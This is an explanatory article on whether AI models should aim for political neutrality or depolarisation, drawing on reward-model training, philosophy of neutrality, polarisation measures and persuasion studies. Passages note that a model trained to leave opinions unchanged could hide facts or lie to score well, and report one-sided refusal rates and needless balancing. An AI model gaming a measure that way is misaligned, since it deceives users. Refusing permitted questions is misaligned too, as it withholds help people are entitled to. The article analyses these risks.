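# Neutrality or depolarisation: choosing a political aim for AI models

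## Political bias, polarisation and the choice of an aim

Many people now ask AI models political questions, such as what a policy would do, what the case for it is, and sometimes how to vote. Some governments and the companies that build the models want the answers to be politically neutral, favouring no side of a political dispute. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that bars US federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to ideology (Fortune, 2025). Some researchers would rather pursue depolarisation, which means having models reduce political division, whether in opinions, in feelings or in beliefs about the other side. The two goals often call for the same answer, but developers have to choose between them when they call for opposite ones.

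### How a model comes by its political answers

A language model is a program that predicts the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. It produces whole answers by repeating this prediction. Developers first train the program on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it again in a second round called post-training.

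Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the common method. The model writes several answers to one prompt and a person ranks them. From many such rankings the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. (In some versions another AI model does the ranking.) The scores have an exact meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then the estimated chance that a person prefers A is

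exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

so an answer that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of the time. Nothing in this procedure sets politics apart from other subjects. If the people who rank the answers prefer a certain slant, even slightly, answers with that slant score higher and the model produces more of them.

Studies that give large models political questionnaires have consistently placed their answers on the libertarian left. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that the dominant explanation is that the raters hold Western liberal values. However, Elle compared seven reward models with US opinion surveys and found that the models tended to favour the same groups' opinions, and that the closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education, which the dominant explanation would not predict.

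Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after post-training by asking them which of two countries had acted more justifiably in incidents such as an airspace incursion. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, all three Western-made models had shifted against China, and three of the four Chinese-made models had shifted towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from no detectable lean to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The experiment covered only seven pairs of models and measured leanings between countries rather than political parties, and a base model may have leanings that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Even so, the experiment traces a good part of this slant to post-training, when developers decide which answers to reward.

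A developer can also steer the finished model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. The user does not see these instructions (Walter, 2025, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses both training and a system prompt. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company rewards in training, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The system prompt also gives the model instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on the Claude website, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

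Such instructions can have large effects. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), researchers told models to favour either individual rights or government authority and measured how far the answers moved, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 4. The average shift in English was 3.10, though it varied considerably between models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) also cites work by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models' scores on political tests shifted with the asker's stated identity, while the questions stayed the same.

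A developer therefore has no natural default. Raters rank political answers by some standard even if nobody has written it down, and a system prompt that omits politics leaves in place whatever the training produced. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) points out that a moderate opinion is also a political position, and that each decision about data or behaviour can introduce a bias. Refusing to discuss politics is a policy too, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, counts refusal without good reason as a form of bias. Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) recounts that conversations with models can shift how people intend to vote, so a model's approach to politics has effects whether or not the developer chose it deliberately.

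### Three kinds of polarisation

A developer who wants to reduce division first has to decide which kind of division to reduce. Researchers have often skipped this step. *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* cites a finding that two-thirds of studies on polarisation do not define the term.

Issue polarisation is how far apart people's opinions on a policy are. A town is highly polarised on immigration if half its residents want to halve it and the other half want to double it, but not if nearly everyone wants a level close to the present one.

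Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Two neighbours who support opposing parties might want almost the same level of immigration and still each dread their child marrying someone from the other party. Researchers treat discomfort with such marriages as one sign of affective polarisation, according to a review of the field, *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026).

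Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the two sides to be. A voter who thinks the other party wants open borders, when most of its supporters would accept a modest increase in immigration, perceives a much wider gap than the real one. Erdogan and colleagues report that social psychologists see such exaggerated differences as a potent source of hostility between groups. This is one reason someone might try to correct these perceptions without trying to change anyone's opinion on the policy itself.

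Ideological and affective polarisation can move in opposite directions. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined political discussion on an online platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, users' posts took more extreme positions, with a shift large enough to move a typical liberal or conservative into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Hostility between the sides fell over the same period. The proposed explanation is that people used the models to express their existing views more politely.

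### The usual measures

The standard way to measure opinions is on a 7-point scale. In one of two experiments on chatbots and polarisation, Walter asked Americans whether the United States should cut the number of immigrants it admits each year, with answers from 1 ("Agree completely") through 4 ("In between") to 7 ("Disagree completely"). Walter measured polarisation as the distance of each answer from the middle of the scale, |opinion − 4|, because the average opinion can miss a change in polarisation. If one person moves from 1 to 2 and another from 7 to 6, their average opinion stays at 4, but their average distance from the middle drops from 3 to 2.

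By this calculation, if a whole group moved together from 4 to 6, its distance from the middle would rise from 0 to 2, even though its members agreed with one another perfectly. Distance from the middle measures how extreme people's views are, which is the same as how divided they are only when people start out on both sides.

Researchers measure feelings with the feeling thermometer. Respondents rate a group or a person from 0 (as cold and negative as possible) to 100 (as warm and positive as possible), with 50 meaning no particular feeling. Affective polarisation is the rating of one's own side minus the rating of the other. Someone who gives 80 to their own party and 30 to the other has a score of 50. That is close to the average of 47.5 that Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* among nearly two thousand American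 Democrats and Republicans. They also measured perceived polarisation, by asking where on a 0–100 scale supporters of each party would stand on an issue and taking the difference, which averaged 49.5.

Thermometer ratings depend on whom respondents have in mind. Kim and colleagues asked about the parties. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* used ratings of six politicians, such as Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Walter asked about a person with a very different opinion. People often dislike the other side's leaders more than its voters, so a 5-point change on one version of the thermometer may not be equivalent to a 5-point change on another.

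To compare effects across scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores typically vary:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation.

In an experiment with two groups, the group averages replace "after" and "before". By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

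In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people talked for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of their outgroup, the political side they do not belong to. Afterwards, their warmth towards the outgroup had risen by 4.3 points on the 100-point thermometer, and the accuracy of their beliefs about its opinions had improved by 0.39 points on a 5-point scale. Measured in standard deviations (d), accuracy improved more than warmth (0.46 versus 0.37), although the raw change in warmth is the larger number. The implied standard deviations are about 11.6 points for warmth (4.3 / 0.37) and about 0.85 points for accuracy (0.39 / 0.46).

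Values of d from different studies are not always comparable. In before-and-after designs, some researchers divide the shift by how much people's ratings vary, and others divide it by how much their changes vary. Dividing by the variation in changes can give a noticeably larger d for the same shift. The size of d also doesn't show whether an effect lasts.

### An aim and a measure

A model's aim is the purpose it is meant to serve, and a measure is what someone scores to judge whether it serves that purpose. The two are easy to confuse because developers tend to announce them together.

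OpenAI's stated aim is objectivity. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores answers to about 500 prompts for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Another AI model grades the answers on a scale where 0 would be perfect. Even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity do not score 0. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and it mainly scores even-handedness, meaning whether requests from opposed political sides get help of equal depth, engagement and quality. Anthropic adds that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

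A model can score well on a test and still miss the aim if the test covers too few situations. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions. The researchers first made each model pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, which is close to the task in the standard industry test. All six did so almost perfectly, whichever side they had picked, averaging 3.87 on a scale where 4 means the answer follows the request completely.

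Then the researchers posed as a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through. The six models now behaved very differently on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly went along with the user. Grok 4.6 tended to argue for the side it had picked itself, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in roughly 88% of their replies. Across all topics and models, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when it clashed with the model's pick, compared with 16% when it matched. All six models would get the same high mark on a test that only asks for arguments. Pradhan and colleagues do not say which behaviour is best, and nobody could judge that without a stated aim.

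Training a model to do well on a measure can widen the gap between the measure and the aim. Stray imagines a developer who, hoping to keep AI from interfering in politics, rewards a model whenever users' voting intentions stay the same. The model could get a perfect score by hiding important information from people who were about to change their minds, or by lying to them. Rewarding depolarisation can go wrong in a similar way. If someone's rating of their own party falls from 80 to 65 while their rating of the other party stays at 30, the thermometer gap shrinks by 15 points, but the person likes the other party no better than before.

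### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user writes: "Immigration has to come down. Why can't the other side see that?"

A model told in its system prompt to be neutral might answer like this, using arguments from the lists Walter drew up for the immigration experiment: "People who want less immigration point to competition for jobs, the cost of local services and limits on how many applicants officials can screen. People who want to keep or raise the current level point to labour shortages, an ageing population and economic growth. The two groups disagree partly about how large these effects are and partly about which matter most."

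A model whose system prompt asks it to reduce division might answer: "Many people on the other side share some of your worries. They also want decent wages and a border that works, but they doubt that lower immigration would bring either. You may have more in common with them than you'd think from the news. Some would support faster, stricter screening, with immigration kept near today's level."

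The first answer would read much the same if the user had called for more immigration. It sets out reasons without trying to change the user's opinion or view of opponents. Nearly every sentence in the second answer is chosen for its likely effect on this particular user. The opening sentences target perceived polarisation and feelings, while the last nudges the user's opinion towards the middle. A developer might want the first two effects without the third. Someone has to choose the aim before the model is released, because the raters who rank these two answers need to know which one to prefer.

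## Deciding what neutrality requires of an answer

A developer who chooses neutrality still has to decide whether it applies to the purpose behind a model's answers, the help the model gives each side, or the effect of the answers on what people think. A model can be neutral in one of these ways and not in another. Philosophers drew these distinctions in a long argument over whether a government may favour one idea of the good life over others. The distinctions apply fairly well to AI models too.

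### Intention, treatment and effect

*Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) divides policy-making into the intentions behind a policy, the policy itself and its likely effects, each with its own kind of neutrality.

A state has neutral intentions if it neither aims to make one way of life more successful than another nor acts on the judgement that one is better. Patten objects that this standard is too permissive. Legislators might give the majority's church official status because they expect this to make citizens respect the state more, without any view on whether the church's teachings are true. Their intentions are neutral, but members of other churches would hardly call the policy neutral. For an AI model, the standard means that the developer must not train or instruct the model to help one side. A company that slanted its model towards the governing party purely to win contracts would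 meet this standard, as would a company that never thought about politics and happened to hire raters who shared a slant.

Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost nothing passes. It requires that a policy, compared with some baseline, make no way of life more successful than its rivals. Success can mean having more followers or being easier to live by. Patten points out that even basic legal freedoms fail this test, since unpopular ways of life lose followers once people are free to leave them. A model would pass only if its answers did not shift opinions or votes towards either side, so an accurate answer about a minister's conviction for fraud would probably fail.

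Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to help or hinder rival ways of life equally, whatever the results. Suppose a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Softball players benefit greatly because there are many of them, while the few cricket players still can't find enough people for a game. The town has treated both groups alike, though the results are very unequal. Conversely, taxing one group's goods at 15% and another's at 25% is unequal treatment even if nobody changes their behaviour. Neutrality of treatment is the idea behind even-handedness, the quality that Anthropic mainly scores. A request for a speech defending abortion rights and a request for a speech opposing them should get equally good help, even if one speech wins over more listeners.

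A state can treat people equally in several ways. It can stay out of a matter and enforce only general rules. It can provide things nearly everyone needs, such as a fire service. Or it can give each group its own equivalent, such as a skateboard park for some residents and a swimming pool for others. A model could likewise decline political questions, help only with matters such as voter registration and the contents of a bill, or argue each side's case equally well. All three are neutral, but a user gets far more from the last.

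Patten regards neutrality as a reason that stronger reasons can outweigh. It rests on the value of giving people a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. A developer who accepts this view can admit that the reasons for being neutral aren't themselves neutral, which answers the common objection that neutrality refutes itself because preferring it is a value judgement. Because neutrality can be outweighed, the developer can also put accuracy first when the two conflict.

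### Neutral compared with what?

The philosopher Joseph Raz set a stricter standard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) examines and defends this standard. For Raz, someone is fully neutral only if they help or hinder both parties equally and act as they do because the effect will be equal. The standard therefore requires neutrality of both effect and intention. If the effects are equal by accident, Raz calls this by-product neutrality.

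Raz used an example from Alan Montefiore to show that neutral conduct can be unfair. Two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. A model is in a similar position if it declines to discuss a referendum in which one campaign has far more money for advertising.

Another of Raz's examples concerns a war between Ethiopia and Somalia. Uruguay had no dealings with either country, but it might have been able to supply a product that only one of them was short of. If withholding the product counts as hindering that country, Uruguay took sides by doing nothing. Yet most people would say it took sides if it began deliveries after the fighting started. Whether Uruguay was neutral depends on the baseline, and Raz saw no rational grounds for preferring one to another. Wojciech Sadurski replied that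 the right baseline is what the warring parties could rationally expect from outsiders. Iwasa answers that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions.

Developers face the same choice. They could compare users' opinions after a conversation with their opinions before it, the opinions they would have formed from reading a newspaper, or the opinions they would hold after hearing the best arguments on every side. The same answer can be neutral by one comparison and slanted by another.

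Raz also distinguished narrow neutrality, which covers only help that the parties want because of their conflict, from comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything relevant to the conflict. Selling weapons to one army violates narrow neutrality, while continuing to sell it food violates only comprehensive neutrality. A developer can realistically promise only narrow neutrality, because it can check that both parties get equally good campaign speeches but not that they benefit equally from help with spreadsheets.

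### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, accept that full neutrality is impossible and propose eight ways to approximate it. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", although Iwasa reads Raz as arguing that states cannot even approximate it. The two positions are easier to reconcile once a developer has chosen a baseline, because departures from neutrality can then be measured against it.

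The eight approximations work at three levels: a single answer, a whole system, or all the AI systems in use. Fisher and colleagues judge each by whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves users in control of the information they get.

| Level | Approximation | What it requires | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
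| Answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information but no direct answer | Clarity, user control |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model may take a side but labels the slant | Safety, fairness |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever asks, and treats comparable topics alike | User control |
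| System | Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's own slant | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | The developer discloses the model's slant | Safety, fairness |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different slants are available | Safety, clarity |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and some are open to question. Uniform neutrality is rated highest, lacking only user control. Its formal definition is M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the model M answers question x in roughly the same way given two different sets of background information, K and L, about the user or the topic. When K and L describe users, a model could satisfy this by giving every user the same one-sided answer, so consistency alone doesn't justify the mark for fairness.

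A pattern of refusals can favour one side, even when each refusal looks safe on its own. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked 18 models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump on 45 topics. The models refused 35.6% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies and 16.9% of those about the negative effects of Trump's. Refusing can also do direct harm, for instance when members of a minority ask about their legal rights.

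Avoidance can mislead subtly. If someone asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model replies with the current share, the user may take this as an endorsement of that share. Reasonable pluralism produces long answers and requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Output transparency leaves the slanted content in place, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people who know about the bias.

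At the system level, uniform neutrality rules out some useful personalisation, such as suggesting a candidate who fits the user's priorities. Reflective neutrality provides this personalisation but risks reinforcing users' existing beliefs. For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's slant on several dimensions, such as economic and social policy, and its likely sources. But the label's usefulness depends on who designs it, since a government could require one that reports how strongly the model supports the current leader.

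Neutrality through diversity does not require any single model to be neutral. It works to some extent for a free press, because readers can compare newspapers. However, most models that researchers have tested lean the same way, and users would have to know each model's slant and take the trouble to consult more than one.

### Four answers to one gun-control question

In a study of how many viewpoints models represent, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked whether the US government should pass stricter gun control or protect broad rights under the Second Amendment, the part of the Constitution that protects gun ownership. Four of the approximations would lead to answers along these lines:

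- Refusal: "I don't discuss gun policy."
- Reasonable pluralism: "People who want stricter laws expect them to prevent killings and suicides. People who want broad gun rights see armed self-defence as a basic freedom and doubt that criminals would obey new laws. Others would keep most current rights but check buyers more carefully."
- Output transparency: "I'd favour stricter laws, because they would probably save lives. This view is more common among Democrats, and it gives self-defence less weight than many gun owners would."
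- Reflective neutrality: a liberal user reads the case for gun control and a conservative user reads the case against it, as in an illustration from an earlier draft by Fisher and colleagues.

The refusal and the pluralist answer treat the two sides alike, but only the pluralist answer helps someone trying to make up their mind. The labelled answer openly favours one side. Reflective neutrality arguably treats the sides equally, since it gives each what it wants to hear, but it contradicts uniform neutrality, under which the answer must not depend on who is asking. A developer therefore can't adopt all eight approximations at once.

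Different approximations can still suit different questions, and Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing among them. A request for an opinion on gun control leads to reasonable pluralism, because there are few enough common positions for a model to describe them all. An instruction to argue for one side leads to a labelled answer. "Who is the best president?" leads to avoidance, because no short answer could cover the range of possible views. A question about whether slavery should exist leads to a direct answer.

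### Should a model leave opinions unchanged?

Some developers might still want to train a model to leave everyone's political views unchanged, despite Stray's warning that it could learn to hide information. The training signal measures how far an opinion moved but not why, so a sound argument and a manipulative one that move someone equally far get the same penalty. If one side has better facts on some question, telling people those facts will move them, so the model scores best by withholding the facts.

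Stray compares this to a known problem in robotics. If engineers penalise a robot for every difference between a room's current and original states, the robot also has an incentive to stop people from moving things. Stray adds that a news service that could never change anyone's views would be dysfunctional. What matters is whether people changed their minds because of good arguments, or because the model manipulated them or left out something important.

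This argument clearly rules out zero effect, but there are other forms of effect neutrality. Zero effect means keeping |o₁ − o₀| as small as possible for every user, where o₀ is the user's opinion before the conversation and o₁ is their opinion afterwards.

A weaker rule would only require the average of o₁ − o₀ across all users to be zero. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of a policy read a full and honest answer, and 15 people on each side switch. The model passes without hiding anything. But if 25 opponents and 5 supporters switch, the model fails, and it could improve its score by hiding the arguments that persuaded the 25. Stray's objection therefore still applies when the good arguments are mostly on one side, which is when hiding them does the most damage.

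Another rule would penalise the model for |o₁ − oᵣ|, where oᵣ is the opinion that similar people reach after reading an accurate and complete account of the issue. Under this rule, hiding a good argument tends to make the score worse, because readers of the reference account have seen that argument. Stray's argument doesn't refute this version, and Patten's definition of neutral effects already includes an "appropriate baseline". However, someone has to choose the reference account, which brings back Raz's doubts about baselines, and a model that tricked people into holding oᵣ would still get a perfect score.

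Developers who want to limit a model's influence can therefore still use its effects as one check among several, if they compare those effects with a good reference and also look at how the model persuades. Stray instead proposes maximum equal approval, which involves asking people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view.

### Models that shift views without trying to

A model's effects on people's political views would matter less if it changed those views only when instructed to. In early 2024, Potter and colleagues tested whether models also do so without instruction, in a study of 935 registered US voters. About three-quarters of them discussed Biden and Trump with one of three models (Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo) for five exchanges, while the rest wrote down their thoughts on political questions. Before and after, participants divided 100 points between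 the candidates to show how they leaned.

The average leaning towards Biden among participants who talked to a model rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Compared with the writing group, the effect was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. Biden's lead in voting intentions grew more, from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, because that measure treated anyone who leaned even slightly towards a candidate as a voter for that candidate. Of the participants who started exactly neutral, 24% moved to Biden.

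Potter and colleagues did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but according to Stray they did tell them to include their "own subjective thoughts". The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can influence voters without being told to, but weaker evidence about models told to keep their opinions to themselves. All three models are also long out of date.

Llama 3 gave the most pro-Biden answers, yet it moved Trump supporters least, from 6.8 to 7.6 points towards Biden. GPT-4, whose answers had the weakest slant, moved them from 8.2 to 11.5. Some Trump supporters complained about an obvious bias and moved further towards Trump. Among neutral participants, however, Llama 3 had the largest effect. Reducing the slant of a text may therefore increase its influence on some readers, so neutral treatment and neutral effects need separate tests.

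In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary use of AI. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events: the Seattle general strike of 1919, and student protests in 1968 for a curriculum that represented ethnic minorities. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers told the model either simply to act as a historian and teacher, or to use a liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

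| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries led to slightly more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's, although nobody had asked for a liberal account. The effect was not statistically detectable when the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. The result comes from only two events, though further checks found that GPT-4o also tended to give similar events a liberal framing.

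The experiment had no group that read nothing, so the 0.10-point difference shows only that the two texts had different effects. GPT-4o may have moved readers to the left, or Wikipedia may have moved them to the right. Calling the difference a bias in GPT-4o means treating Wikipedia as neutral. Even so, the study shows why accuracy is not enough for neutrality of effect, because two accurate summaries of the same strike can leave readers with different opinions about strikes.

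A model's average position can hide such effects. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with US legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall, but only because strong positions on particular topics cancelled each other out. A user who asks about one of those topics therefore gets a strong position. Voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that model's position.

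### False balance on questions of fact

Equal treatment can mislead when two sides disagree about a fact and the evidence clearly favours one of them. If a model gives equal space to the claims that vaccines do and do not cause autism, readers will think the question is open. This is false balance, an old problem in journalism.

A rule against it needs a way to tell open questions from settled ones. Fisher and colleagues concede that their decision tree struggles with "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people disagree about whether the answer is contested. Balancing can also spread to questions that call for a direct answer. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to 68.8% of questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by presenting several perspectives, and avoided another 16.7%. The researchers thought that these questions needed no balancing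 at all. (Rights are moral claims rather than facts, and the human check agreed with only 75% of the automatic labels, so the percentages are approximate.)

Wikipedia addresses this problem with its neutral-point-of-view policy, which requires editors to represent significant views fairly and in proportion to their standing in reliable sources. Two opposing views therefore don't automatically get half the article each. An article on climate change can state the human cause as a fact, while an article on gun control has to describe several positions that have serious support.

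A developer could put this policy into a system prompt almost word for word, but this would raise two difficulties. People would argue about which sources are reliable instead of which views to include, and that question is often just as political. The policy also depends on Wikipedia's editing process. Research suggests that articles with many editors of opposing views are at least as neutral as comparable sources, while articles with few or like-minded editors tend to reflect those editors' bias. No political opponent revises a model's answer before the user reads it.

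It often helps to separate the factual part of a question from the part that depends on values. Whether waiting periods reduce gun suicides is a factual matter, and the model should report the evidence even if it favours one side. People's values determine whether such a reduction justifies the burden on gun owners, so the model can treat both sides equally on that part. This division fits Patten's view of neutrality well, since accuracy is the kind of reason that can outweigh neutrality. The two parts are not always easy to separate, though, because people also disagree about what the evidence shows.

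### Including every significant view

Iwasa gives a simple argument against answering the value part of a question from the middle. Suppose one citizen wants −4 units of some policy and another wants 6. The state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, the same policy favours that citizen. In a large population there is almost never a point equally far from everyone. The argument applies to a government that has to pick one amount and to a model that always recommends a compromise, but a model can also describe several positions without picking any.

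Overton pluralism turns this possibility into a standard. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that count as reasonable in public debate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced the standard alongside two others. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model takes on whichever perspective the user requests, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a given population do.

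Poole-Dayan and colleagues made Overton pluralism measurable. If W(x) is the set of reasonable views on question x, then

coverage = (number of views in W(x) that the answer represents) / (number of views in W(x)).

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, asked for their opinions on 60 questions, and grouped them by which of one another's statements they agreed with. Each person also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. An answer counted as covering a view if the people who held that view gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

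The gun-control question produced six distinct views. Suppose an answer represents only two of them: the view that laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed view that about 5% held. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. If each view is weighted by its share of supporters, the score doubles to about 0.66. The unweighted score protects small groups, but it counts a rare opinion as much as the majority's, which weighting prevents. Which score to use depends on whether neutrality is owed to views or to the people who hold them.

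The average model scored 0.39 out of 1 on the unweighted measure. Even when Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it, the score was only 0.69. Developers can probably improve on this. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model to include more perspectives. Its score on one test rose to 41.3, compared with 23.2 when they only prompted the model for several views. A program judged the coverage, so the test doesn't show that people who hold those views would feel represented.

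The standard doesn't by itself prevent false balance. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A widespread false belief therefore counts as reasonable under the second condition. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions that facts alone can't settle, but a developer can't control what users ask.

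Covering more views may not make a model look more neutral either. On 15 political questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared seven models' coverage with people's judgments of their political slant from an earlier study. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage but ranked second most slanted in the earlier study. With only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a plausible explanation is that a bland, centrist answer on gun control may offend neither party while leaving out most of the six views.

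## Deciding what depolarisation means and whether it is worth pursuing

A developer who wants a model to reduce division could try to bring opinions closer together, make people less hostile or correct their beliefs about the other side. Many people who worry about polarisation care more about whether citizens excuse cheating by their own party and whether opponents can have a useful conversation. These are five separate aims, and a model could succeed at one while failing at another.

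### Five aims under one name

Suppose a user writes, "The other party will steal the next election. We have to stop them by any means." A model aiming for neutrality would reply differently from one aiming for depolarisation.

| Aim | Possible measure | Reply to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate opinions | Distance from the middle of an opinion scale | Suggests a compromise on election law, such as stricter identity checks with easier registration |
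| Less hostility | Warmth towards the outgroup | Describes a volunteer from the other party who counts votes honestly |
| Accurate beliefs about opponents | Gap between what people guess and what surveys find | Gives the share of the other party's supporters who say they would accept defeat |
| Less support for undemocratic practices | Agreement that one's own party should reject elections it loses | Explains why "any means" would destroy the user's own right to vote a government out |
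| Better conversations | Whether people can state an opponent's view in a way the opponent accepts | Helps the user plan a talk with a relative who votes for the other party |

Existing chatbots pursue different kinds of depolarisation. Walter's depolarising chatbot argues for the midpoint of the opinion scale, while chatbots that play a member of the outgroup are meant to reduce hostility and correct false beliefs.

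### When one aim improves and another worsens

The best evidence on how these aims interact comes from a megastudy, an experiment that tests many treatments at once on the same population with the same measures. For *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues invited academics and campaigners to propose short online exercises. They received 252 proposals from 419 people in 17 countries and chose 25 with the help of 29 experts. They randomly assigned 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans to one treatment or a control condition, and scored their attitudes from 0 to 100.

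The hostility score combined a feeling thermometer with how much of a real 50 cents participants gave to a stranger from the other party. Those who did no exercise gave 17.6 cents on average. Because the score measured only hostility toward the other party, people couldn't improve it by liking their own party less.

Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced hostility, six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. Some of them pushed two of these attitudes in opposite directions:

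| Treatment | Hostility | Support for undemocratic practices | Support for partisan violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text saying that most people in both parties are tired of polarisation | −10.2 | Rose | No clear change |
| Writing about a likable person from the other party | Fell | Rose | No clear change |
| Video about the collapse of democracy | Fell | −4.7 | +2.3 |
| Survey results on how few opponents support undemocratic actions | Fell | −5.8 | −1.6 |
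| Video of people learning that the other side is less extreme than they thought | Fell | −2.2 | −2.8 |

The text about tired majorities produced the second-largest reduction in hostility, but it made readers more willing to let their own party break democratic rules. Voelkel and colleagues found no single explanation for such backfires, which came from different political groups in different treatments. The video about democratic collapse showed unrest and repression in countries such as Venezuela and Turkey, and ended with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It increased support for violence among the most conservative Republicans, possibly because many Republicans regard the events of that day as a legitimate protest.

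Extremity and hostility can also move in opposite directions, as they did on the platform where users' posts became more extreme but less hostile after the release of ChatGPT.

Describing political opponents' views accurately usually reduces hostility, because people tend to exaggerate how extreme their opponents are. In *Polarization, Democracy, and Political Violence in the United States*, a review of a decade of research, Kleinfeld (2023) writes that American voters are less divided on policy than they think, and that the most politically engaged people misjudge the division most (quoted in The Democratic Strategist's *Dems Take Note*).

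Accurate information about the other party can also increase hostility. If a user guesses that 20% of the other party's supporters want to abolish a programme the user depends on, and the real figure is 60%, an accurate answer will probably make the user more hostile. A model trained only to raise thermometer ratings would learn to leave the figure out, but a model that aims at accuracy should give it anyway.

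### The case for reducing division

The most direct argument for depolarisation is that hostility between parties makes ordinary cooperation harder. *Tribalism in America* describes experiments with 1,210 Americans in May 2019, in which participants could give money to another person, trust them with it or pay into a shared fund. Party membership affected their behaviour in all three situations, and the bias was stronger than in similar experiments from the Obama years. Voelkel and colleagues also cite research linking hostility to avoiding family and romantic relationships across party lines, discrimination at work and a weaker collective response to COVID-19.

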